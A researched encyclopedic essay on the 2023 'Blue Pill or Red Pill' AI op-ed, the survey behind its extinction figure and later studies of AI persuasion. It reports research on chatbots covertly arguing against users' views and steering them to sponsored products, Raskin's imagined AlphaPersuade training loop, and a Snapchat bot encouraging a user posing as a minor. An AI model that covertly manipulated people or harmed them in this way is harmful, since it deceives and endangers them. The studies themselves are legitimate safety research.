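# The 2023 "Blue Pill or Red Pill" Op-Ed on AI by Harari, Harris and Raskin

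## What the essay said, who wrote it and when it appeared

*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* is an opinion essay about artificial intelligence by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, which The New York Times published on 24 March 2023. They argue that AI systems now handle language well enough to manipulate the beliefs and institutions that people build with language. They want companies to release such systems no faster than societies can absorb them.

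Harari is a historian best known for *Sapiens*, a popular history of humankind in which he credits shared stories such as religions, nations and money with letting strangers cooperate in large numbers. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of social media. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google, as Lester Holt mentions in the television interview *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*. Both men had warned about social media in the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Neither opposes AI as such, and Raskin has worked since 2017 on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication.

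OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022, and Microsoft and Google then raced to offer their own AI tools, as Mollman (2023) recounted in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, a same-day Fortune report on the essay. On 14 March 2023, ten days before the essay appeared, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, which is the essay's main example. GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language.

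Their title comes from *The Matrix*, a 1999 film in which machines keep humanity inside a simulated world. The hero must choose between a blue pill, which would return him to comfortable ignorance, and a red pill, which would show him the truth. The second half of the title says the blue pills have run out, meaning that ignoring AI is no longer an option. The essay mentions the film but not the pills. Harari and colleagues write that the machines in *The Matrix* had to connect to human brains, whereas an AI that had mastered language could surround people with illusions using words alone.

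The print edition ran the essay on page A18 under a plainer headline, "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us". That seems to have been the first online headline too. Daniela Tafani of the University of Pisa told an Italian mailing list the next morning that the Times had replaced it after a few hours. In an early online version, Harari and colleagues wanted institutions fit for a "post-A.I. world". This later became "an A.I. world", so quotations of the essay do not always match.

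### The argument in steps

The essay is a five-minute read, and it moves by images more than by steps. Laid out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Many experts see a serious risk of catastrophe. Half the respondents to a 2022 survey put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10 percent or more. The authors compare this to boarding a plane when half its engineers give it a 10 percent chance of crashing.
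2. People make their culture out of language. Law, money, religion, art, nations, friendships and computer code all depend on it.
3. AI systems now command language, under which the authors include sounds and images. They can therefore manipulate everything in step 2.
4. A weaker kind of AI has already done great harm. The systems behind social media feeds only choose which human-made posts people see, yet the authors blame them for polarization, worse mental health and the unraveling of democracy. Nobody fixed the problem, because institutions had become entangled with social media: they depended on it too heavily to correct it.
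5. So companies should deploy AI no faster than cultures can safely absorb it, and world leaders should buy time to update institutions that date from the 19th century.

The essay's argument depends mostly on manipulation and entanglement. Manipulation is the harm, and entanglement, which is easy to underrate, is the reason to act quickly. If a society could release a technology, watch what happened and repair the damage afterwards, it would have much less reason to hold anything back. Harari and colleagues argue that the damage from social media was never repaired, so the time to act on AI is "before our politics, our economy and our daily life become dependent on ...".

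The survey matters less to the essay's argument than its place near the top suggests. It concerns extinction or disempowerment by future systems, while nearly everything after it concerns the effects of language models on culture and politics. A reader could accept the case for slow deployment even while thinking the extinction figure worthless. Taking the figure very seriously, moreover, might lead a reader to want a different remedy.

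The essay compares AI with medicine, pointing out that drug companies must put a product through safety checks before they sell it and that biotech labs cannot release new viruses to impress shareholders. Applied to AI, this would be a fairly definite policy that no system could be released until its maker had shown it to be safe. The authors never propose such a policy, and Mollman wrote the same day that they offered no specific ideas on regulation or legislation.

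Much of the rest is rhetoric. The authors write that humanity has "summoned an alien intelligence" with "godlike powers", and that AI is seizing the master key to civilization, "from bank vaults to holy sepulchers". Descartes's demon, Plato's cave and the Buddhist idea of Maya appear in a single sentence. None of this supports the op-ed's claims, and some of it obscures who is acting. On the Italian mailing list, a correspondent named Beppe objected that the master-key sentence attributes a will to a tool, when ordinary companies pursuing profit make the decisions. The authors partly concede this, since they expect the new capacities to "again be used to gain profit and power". One of the more dramatic lines is an actual prediction, though a hedged one, that humans might no longer run the US presidential race by 2028.

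Harari, Harris and Raskin also answer two objections. The first is that AI could help defeat cancer or solve the climate crisis. They reply that such benefits are worth little if the foundation beneath them collapses. The second is that a slower West would lose to China. They reply that uncontrolled deployment could itself cause the West to lose. They give no reasoning for this second reply in the essay, but Harris and Raskin had been giving a talk that includes it.

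### The talk behind the essay

Nearly all of the essay's structure comes from *The A.I. Dilemma*, a presentation Harris and Raskin gave to invited audiences shortly before GPT-4 came out. Tristan Harris later told the podcaster Sam Harris, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, that he and Raskin had interviewed what he called the top 100 people in AI in January 2023, turned the results into a presentation and taken it to New York, Washington and San Francisco.

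In the talk, Harris and Raskin already use the airplane analogy, the comparison with drug testing, the point about entanglement and the reply about China. They call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and language models the second. They also use two labels that aren't in the essay, "curation AI" for systems that choose what people see and "creation AI" for systems that produce it. They quote Harari's line that AI is to the symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one, and credit him with the idea that a nonhuman author of persuasive stories would be the first since the advent of religion.

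The talk often gives examples where the essay uses images. Harris told the audience that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. Microsoft was building the chatbot into the Windows taskbar. Snapchat had just added one to its app, which had many young users. When Raskin tested it by posing as a 13-year-old about to go away with someone 18 years older, it replied with encouragement. That was only one conversation with one product, but it shows that a company released something it had not checked properly.

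Raskin described an imagined system for manipulation called AlphaPersuade, after AlphaGo, the program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Two copies of a model would each receive a secret topic and try to get the other to speak well of it. Over millions of rounds, Raskin argued, the model would become better at persuasion than any known human. Raskin called this possible with existing technology but did not claim that anyone had built it. The essay keeps the conclusion that AI could exploit human weaknesses "with superhuman efficiency" but omits the account of how this might come about.

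The reply about China is also much fuller. Harris and Raskin had heard from AI researchers that Chinese developers closely followed American ones and gained a great deal from openly available models. They cited a Facebook language model meant only for researchers that leaked onto the internet within days. They argued that fewer public releases would therefore slow China down as well. They added that the Chinese government considered language models unsafe because it could not control their output, and was keeping them from its own public. Meanwhile, American labs could continue their research privately at full speed. This position is coherent, but it holds only as long as the lead over China depends on research and not on the money and experience gained from customers.

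They wanted only to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models, and Harris said this did not mean stopping research. They relayed two proposals that others had made to them, that companies should have to know who gets access to a new model and that a developer should be liable if a leaked model does damage. Raskin also imagined a televised discussion among the heads of the labs and leading safety experts. None of these ideas appeared in the essay.

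The talk confirms that the survey is only loosely connected to the rest of the argument. Harris and Raskin cite it near the start and again later, but they tell the audience that the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI becomes smarter than humans, improves itself and kills everyone, is "not what we're here to talk about", though they call it a real concern. Their prediction about elections is blunter than the essay's. They say 2024 "will be the last human election", meaning that human candidates might remain as figureheads while the side with more computing power won.

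### How the press took it

Steven Levy, a technology journalist, heard the talk and wrote about it for WIRED in March under the title "How to Start an AI Panic". According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, Levy compared its rhetoric to the tone of *The Social Dilemma*, which he likened to *Reefer Madness*, the overwrought anti-cannabis film of the 1930s. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes Levy's own, milder summary, in which he agreed that companies should be thoughtful about how they roll out AI but complained that it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". Levy was criticizing how the talk was presented, without rebutting its request.

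The Center for Humane Technology released the talk *The AI Dilemma* (2023) as a podcast episode on 24 March, the day the essay appeared. By 11 May the YouTube version had passed 1.6 million views, according to the Center's follow-up episode, *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), in which Harris and Raskin answered common objections. They also clarified what they meant by deploying too fast. They accept that developers may need to test AI with real people, but they oppose building an immature technology into basic social infrastructure right away, because economic dependence follows quickly.

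Reactions to the essay were sharply divided. In South Africa, Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) introduced Harari as something like the world's conscience. Roger Berkowitz's *AI Devouring Human Culture* (2023), published on the site of Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center, described the essay as a "dismal" but serious warning about culture. Anne Applebaum of The Atlantic and Mehdi Hasan of MSNBC shared the essay with their many followers.

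Others were scathing. Applebaum's colleague Charlie Warzel called it "bananas". The technology researcher Jathan Sadowski saw "three idiots telling scary sci-fi stories about AI with flashlights under their chins". Tafani called it "criti-hype", a term for criticism that accepts the industry's claims about its own power but presents them as threats instead of promises. Noah Giansiracusa, an academic who went through the essay passage by passage in a thread the next day, called the airplane analogy "wildly misleading". Several of these verdicts come from a Daily Beast article that is itself an attack on Harris, so they show the harshest reactions and not the range of opinion. The article also places the talk a month after the open letter described below, which cannot be right, since Harris and Raskin gave it before GPT-4 was public.

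### The open letter of the same month

All three authors also signed a better-known document, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies. People often confuse the letter with the essay, and some get their order wrong. The letter is dated 22 March, two days before the essay, and OODA Loop describes the essay as a follow-up to it.

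The essay reached the public before the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The institute held the letter under embargo until about 28 March. Kahn (2023) reported on it in Fortune on 29 March, when the letter had just over 1,100 signatories, and TechPlugged's *Tech Leaders and AI Experts Call for Six-Month Pause* placed the essay in the week before. The institute's staff concede in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people shared the letter on social media too early, and that someone added false signatures before the institute was ready.

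The letter is much more specific than the essay. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits. The institute also proposed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-made content and liability for harm. In its FAQ, it suggested the amount of computation used in a training run as a workable way to judge whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4.

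Harari, Harris and Raskin named no period or mechanism, and they wrote about deployment, not training. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a six-month pause in training but exempted systems already on the market, so a lab could have complied while putting GPT-4 into phones and classrooms everywhere, which is the outcome the three writers feared. A lab that trained ever larger models in private and released none of them would have broken the pause but done everything Harris and Raskin asked for in their talk.

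The essay and the letter share a motive. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave the letter's key message as "Our societies need time to adapt", which also fits the essay's argument. Wanting a training pause does not conflict with wanting slower deployment. Still, in under a month Harris and Raskin went from assuring an audience that they did not want to stop research to signing a letter that would have halted the most advanced research.

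## The airplane comparison and the survey behind it

Harari, Harris and Raskin compare AI to a plane that half its engineers distrust. They base the comparison on a survey of what they call "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies. They write that half of those surveyed put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. Between June and August 2022, 738 of them answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17 percent.

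The essay misdescribes the respondents. AI Impacts could invite anyone with a paper at either conference, including university researchers and students, and did not specifically target the companies that build large language models. "Over 700" is also the number of respondents to the whole survey, and far fewer people answered the question that produced the essay's figure.

### Three questions about catastrophe

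In the broadest of its three questions on the subject, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 559 people who answered, 48 percent gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance, while a quarter gave it zero. The median answer was 5 percent.

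AI Impacts also asked some respondents one of two narrower questions. The first was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 149 answers was 5 percent. The second was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same thing. The median of the 162 answers was 10 percent.

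The essay's "half" is exactly true only for the question about control, where 81 of those 162 people answered 10 percent or more. It is close for the broad question, where 48 percent of 559 people, or roughly 270, did so. But on the question about AI advances in general, which sounds most like the claim people usually repeat, the median answer was 5 percent. Harris blurred the questions about control and AI advances in general. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* quotes the 10 percent figure attached both to "future AI systems" and to "human inability to control future AI systems".

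The 10 percent median for extinction through loss of control is odd because it is higher than the median for extinction from AI in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, since people could also deliberately use it to make weapons, for example. Extinction through loss of control therefore cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. If the same people had answered both questions consistently, each person's number for loss of control would have been no higher than their number for AI in general, so the median would have been no higher either.

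Different people answered the two questions, however, so the result doesn't require anyone to have contradicted themselves. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the true median is close to the boundary between 5 and 10 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few answers either way could move the median from one to the other. The group's other explanation is the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a specific, story-like event more probable than the general category that contains it. Under either explanation, the 10 percent figure is a poor choice for a headline.

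### The fact-checks

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in the spring of 2023. Her most quoted finding was that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who repeated this finding in her Techdirt article, called it quite a stretch to turn 81 people, some of them students, into half of all AI researchers, and asked The New York Times to correct the op-ed. She also objected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, sponsored AI Impacts, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025.

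Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people invited and got a response rate of 4 percent. Sundin also showed how easily someone could spin the same survey into an optimistic headline. On the broad question, 50 people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50 percent or more, while 110 put the chance of an extremely good outcome that high. The average answers were 14 percent for extremely bad and 24 percent for extremely good.

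Sundin's point about selective quotation is fair, but the 4 percent figure measures the wrong thing. Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys in the series, explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that her team keeps the survey short by showing most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. People who didn't answer a question may not have been shown it. In the 2023 survey, an average of 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it.

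Random assignment does leave a small group. With 162 answers, a finding of "half" has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in either direction, but that is a much smaller problem than a 96 percent refusal rate would be.

Only 17 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted for the survey replied, and those who did may have been unusually worried about AI. Grace's best evidence against this is that, in the 2023 survey, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5 percent, as everyone else. Such people seem unlikely to have signed up out of fear of extinction, especially as the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

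Some researchers stayed away for the opposite reason. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, complaining that the survey gave no mechanism for extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people ignore survey emails and leave juniors to answer them.

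These weaknesses are real, but they probably do not explain the 5 percent median. In the 2023 data, seniority made little difference to how people rated extremely bad outcomes. Estimates were much higher in a group that did select itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard gave a median estimate between 40 and 60 percent before it began.

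The essay could accurately have said that at least half of the machine learning researchers who answered the survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more, and that nearly half put it at 10 percent or more. That claim is less dramatic and does not mention AI companies, but it would still surprise most readers.

### The larger survey of 2023

Grace's team repeated the survey in October 2023, seven months after the essay, and invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers. The team also added a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years.

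| What respondents estimated | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2022: gave at least 10% | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 5% | not given | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 10% | 50% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
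| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The larger sample only partly supports the critics. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, so the essay's "half" is at the top of a fairly narrow range. On the broad question, though, the share giving at least 10 percent fell by ten points in a year, and the average answer fell from 14 to 9 percent. The illogical ordering also returned. Loss of control again scored higher than AI in general, although the gap, 51 percent to 47, could still be chance.

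Despite their concern, the researchers were split on whether AI progress should slow down. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent preferred somewhat or much slower progress, 39 percent preferred somewhat or much faster, and 27 percent chose the current speed. The question was about AI progress in general rather than deployment, so the answers don't directly measure support for the essay's proposal. But an argument for slowing down that cites these researchers is incomplete unless it mentions the split. They agreed much more about safety research, which 70 percent thought society should prioritize more.

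The 2023 survey also contains a result that would have supported the essay better than the extinction figure. Of the 1,345 people who rated a list of possible AI harms over the next thirty years, 79 percent thought the manipulation of large-scale public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 86 percent thought the same of the spread of false information, such as deepfakes. Most of the essay is about these harms. The survey doesn't show whether respondents thought such harms were likely or only that they would be terrible.

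Other groups have given lower odds of extinction. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and others that asked how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and 3 percent among AI experts. Part of the gap with the AI Impacts survey comes from the question, which had a deadline and left out disempowerment. But the superforecasters' median was still about eight times lower than that of AI experts who answered the same question. It is not obvious which group to trust, because the AI experts know the technology but the superforecasters have a record of good forecasts, mostly on short-range questions.

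RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". The researchers surveyed described their concerns in their own words, and the themes included misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think misinformation is the more pressing problem and still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent when asked for a number.

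AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, which should show whether opinion changed as the models improved. At the end of October 2025, Grace said the results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared on the group's blog by mid-April 2026.

### How far the plane comparison holds

An engineer who gives an aircraft a 10 percent chance of crashing can cite evidence such as a cracked part or the record of similar aircraft. The respondents to the AI Impacts survey had no comparable evidence. Giansiracusa objected that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, whereas the estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers".

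The survey itself gives this some support. In 2022, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. When the question was instead when machines could take over every occupation, which should be nearly the same thing, the date moved to 2164, so the answers depend heavily on wording. The Karger study found an even larger effect, which Grace discusses in her FAQ. When the researchers first gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the group's estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that she knows of only one case of this effect, and that someone who meant one in a million would probably have entered 0 or 1 percent, not 5.

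The respondents are better at near-term questions. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 352 experts in the 2016 survey forecast the next few years of AI milestones remarkably well, with only one result, on the video game Angry Birds, falling outside their 90 percent range. That is a reason to listen to them about what AI will soon be able to do, but it gives much less support to their views on extinction, which has no track record to learn from.

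Giansiracusa also suspected AI experts of bias, since they benefit when AI looks powerful, while airlines benefit from getting passengers safely to their destination. This bias may well affect a chief executive raising money, but it explains the survey results less well, because the median answer in 2023 was at least 5 percent among both academics and people in industry.

Sundin's more basic complaint was that there was no airplane. Nobody in 2023 knew how to build the superintelligent AI that the extinction scenario assumes, so asking researchers about its risks was like asking the Wright brothers, at the time of their first flight, about the dangers of a jumbo jet. This objection was strong then but has since lost some of its force. By late 2026, AI systems can work on their own for hours at a time and do a growing share of the leading labs' research. Some of the people building them now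 give their own odds of extinction. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Hubinger resembles the engineer in the essay's comparison much more closely than most conference-paper authors did in 2022. Hubinger's estimate is still a judgment, though, and the dangerous machine is some way off. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Later progress also doesn't make the 2022 figures more reliable, because respondents gave them before most of it had happened.

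Grace makes a more modest case for paying attention to such guesses. The surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People used to say that none were, which would have been reassuring if true. She adds that governments have to guess anyway, because deciding to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on how large its harms and benefits will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would rather have the open guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

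On those terms, part of the airplane comparison still holds. Passengers who heard that half the engineers had a vague bad feeling about a plane would want someone to inspect it before takeoff, even if no engineer could defend a figure of 10 percent. Grace takes much the same view of her own survey. She sees the estimates as more a reason for urgent and more dedicated analysis than for acting on the exact numbers.

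## Whether command of language gives AI power over a society

Harari, Harris and Raskin call language "the operating system of human culture" and write that AI can now hack it. This is the essay's central claim, and it is easier to test than a forecast of extinction because it concerns software people were already using in March 2023.

### What the claim means

The claim builds on the idea in *Sapiens* that shared stories hold large societies together only while people believe them. Money is the standard example. As Harari explained to the journalist Ezra Klein in a May 2026 interview, *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion*, a stranger will hand over bread for a dollar only as long as everybody believes in the dollar. Laws, gods and nations work much the same way. People share stories about them through language, and whoever makes the stories shapes the institutions. Humans used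 to make all of these stories. If AI starts making a large share of them, the argument goes, it gains power over everything that depends on them.

This argument has a gap, because being able to make a story is different from being able to get people to share it. A new story about money changes nothing until a great many people accept it. The computing metaphor has the same gap, since a programmer can know an operating system's language perfectly and still have no access to anyone's computer.

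The essay conflates three claims of very different strength: that AI produces fluent language, that it persuades people better than other people do, and that AI, or whoever runs it, can steer a whole culture. Anyone who had used GPT-4 could see that it was fluent, but the essay treats that fluency as if it proved the other two claims.

The op-ed says that AI "can now hack" the operating system of civilization. A month later, Harari wrote in his own essay for The Economist, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*, that AI had already done so.

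### The objections of 2023

The mathematician Giansiracusa made the most useful objection, which was that a speaker has to find out how people respond to words in order to manipulate them, and GPT-4 could not. Donald Trump could watch a crowd react to a speech and see what supporters did afterwards. Google knew which ads a person was likely to click. A chatbot might manipulate someone by accident, as when one urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, but it got no feedback on whether its words had worked.

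Harari and colleagues ask what will happen when computers become as unbeatable in art, politics or religion as they are at chess. Giansiracusa rejected the comparison because chess has rigid rules and a defined win, while nobody can say what it would mean to win at religion. Giansiracusa also disputed the claim that AI could make people pull the trigger "just by telling us the right story". That would take a system that has goals and plans how to achieve them, and the essay had treated both abilities as part of language without saying so. Words like "godlike" also gave free advertising to companies that Giansiracusa already considered too powerful.

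Even so, Giansiracusa called the essay's recommendations "spot on". He praised the comparison with drug testing and the warning that democracy is a conversation that breaks down once someone hacks its language. He expected chatbots to serve the profits of the companies that own them, much as social media does, which he considered reason enough to deploy them more slowly.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who has worked at Microsoft since 2006, objected to treating AI as a creature. In a January 2023 essay for Tablet, he wrote that "there is no AI", only programs that mash up people's writing using huge statistical tables. He saw the apparent mind as a new form of collaboration among the people who did the writing. His April essay in The New Yorker, *There Is No A.I.*, argued that people can control the technology but must first stop mythologizing it. Lanier still saw a danger, and told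 Florence Read of UnHerd that people could use the new technologies to destroy themselves.

Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari* similarly complains that Harari's Economist essay confuses the tool with its users. ChatGPT produces nothing until somebody types a prompt, so it cannot intend to hack anything, "at least not now". This is a good objection to the phrase "alien intelligence" but a weaker one to the argument. If a few companies or governments could use a tool to steer a society's beliefs, that society would be in serious trouble even if the tool had no intentions.

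Pierre Lemieux, who answered the Economist essay for Econlib in May 2023, took the danger more seriously but disliked Harari's remedy, a regulator for AI like the one for medicines. Lemieux described a race between building something like intelligence and educating people well enough that neither robots nor tyrants could swindle them. He feared that a state in control of AI would use it against disobedient citizens, and thought it safer to leave AI free and spread among many people. A reader called MarkW commented that "Attention is scarce, not text" and doubted that a flood of AI propaganda would find an audience.

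### AI against human persuaders

When the essay appeared, there was little evidence that AI persuaded better than people do, but there is now a great deal. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had about 42,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which side to argue, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average conversation moved them by about 9 points compared with a control group. Conversations with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than short written messages by the same models. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

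The essay is largely wrong to predict that AI will persuade people by exploiting "the weaknesses, biases and addictions of the human mind". In the experiments, AI was most persuasive when told to give people facts and evidence. Telling it to appeal to a person's moral values worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

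But about 30 percent of the checkable claims were inaccurate when the researchers combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, compared with 16 percent on average. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deception more directly by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase, and telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

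The 2025 study did not include human rivals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with five groups of human persuaders in text chats about British policy. The champion debaters among them chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, against control | AI's lead |
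|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also raised more money in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children at the end. Compared with a chat about something else, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased them by 6.6 pence.

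Most of AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The models answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. The essay's phrase "superhuman efficiency" is a fair description of this, though the skill involved is closer to instant recall than to psychological insight.

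The results hold up fairly well outside this research group. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Smithsonian magazine reports a study in which chatbots shifted voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, though by much less in the United States. So AI can now out-persuade most people in a text conversation that both sides have agreed to. Nobody has shown that it can do so in speech, or that it can out-persuade someone the listener already knows and trusts.

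### From a conversation to a culture

Steering a society requires lasting influence, and most of these persuasive effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Neither AI nor the canvassers detectably influenced a new donation.

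Persuasion also requires an audience. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. When researchers pay people to talk politics with a chatbot, the participants receive the message. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that outside such experiments, getting someone's attention is the hard part, a point MarkW made in 2023. People may also resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that Americans and Britons found political outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when it aimed to persuade them.

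An AI that people already use every day would not need to win their attention, and could slip its arguments in unannounced. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those then had a single conversation in which the AI argued openly. The covert campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved it by 21. (These figures refer to a yes-or-no question, so they are not comparable with the points on a 0-to-100 scale above.)

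The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. But real chatbots, like the covert one, can't make users sit through a political argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

That is the best evidence so far against the claim that AI can steer a culture, but it isn't conclusive. A one-point effect is trivial for an individual but could decide a close election if a popular assistant produced it across a whole electorate. Nobody has shown that the effect would carry over from one economic policy to votes.

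Covert influence also seems to work much better when people want help with a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored, then had 2,012 people pick a book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. When the assistant tried to persuade people, they picked sponsored books nearly three times as often. Few people have firm views about which e-book to read next, but they often do about politics.

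For a belief to take hold in a culture, people also have to pass it on. Costello's team asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. Talking to a model that debunked a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts, but talking to one that promoted it had little effect. This is encouraging, although a mock post is a weak substitute for what people tell their friends.

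Power over a culture might not require winning arguments. Berkowitz took the essay's main warning to be that AI could consume human culture, and Giansiracusa found that part plausible. AI would only need to produce work that sells, even if it isn't great art. Hackenburg's team suggests that the companies supplying the models could also gain influence. If every campaign uses the same few systems, those companies decide which positions the systems will argue for. The persuasion experiments don't measure either possibility.

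### Which objections have weakened

Giansiracusa's point about feedback has weakened the most. For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is roughly the feedback that Giansiracusa said chatbots lacked, and the system resembles a modest version of the AlphaPersuade system that Raskin had imagined.

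The gains were small, however. The method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of openly available models and well under one point to that of the leading commercial ones. But it made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Assistants that remember past conversations and act through a user's accounts could collect far richer feedback, since they can see some of what the user does next.

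The chess objection has weakened for individual opinions, because a change in a survey answer gives a system a score it can learn to raise. The objection still holds for politics or religion as a whole. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, so it is no longer true that a model does nothing between prompts. But people chose the goal in all of these experiments, so the results are evidence of what campaigns, companies and governments could do with AI, and provide very little evidence of what AI would do for its own reasons.

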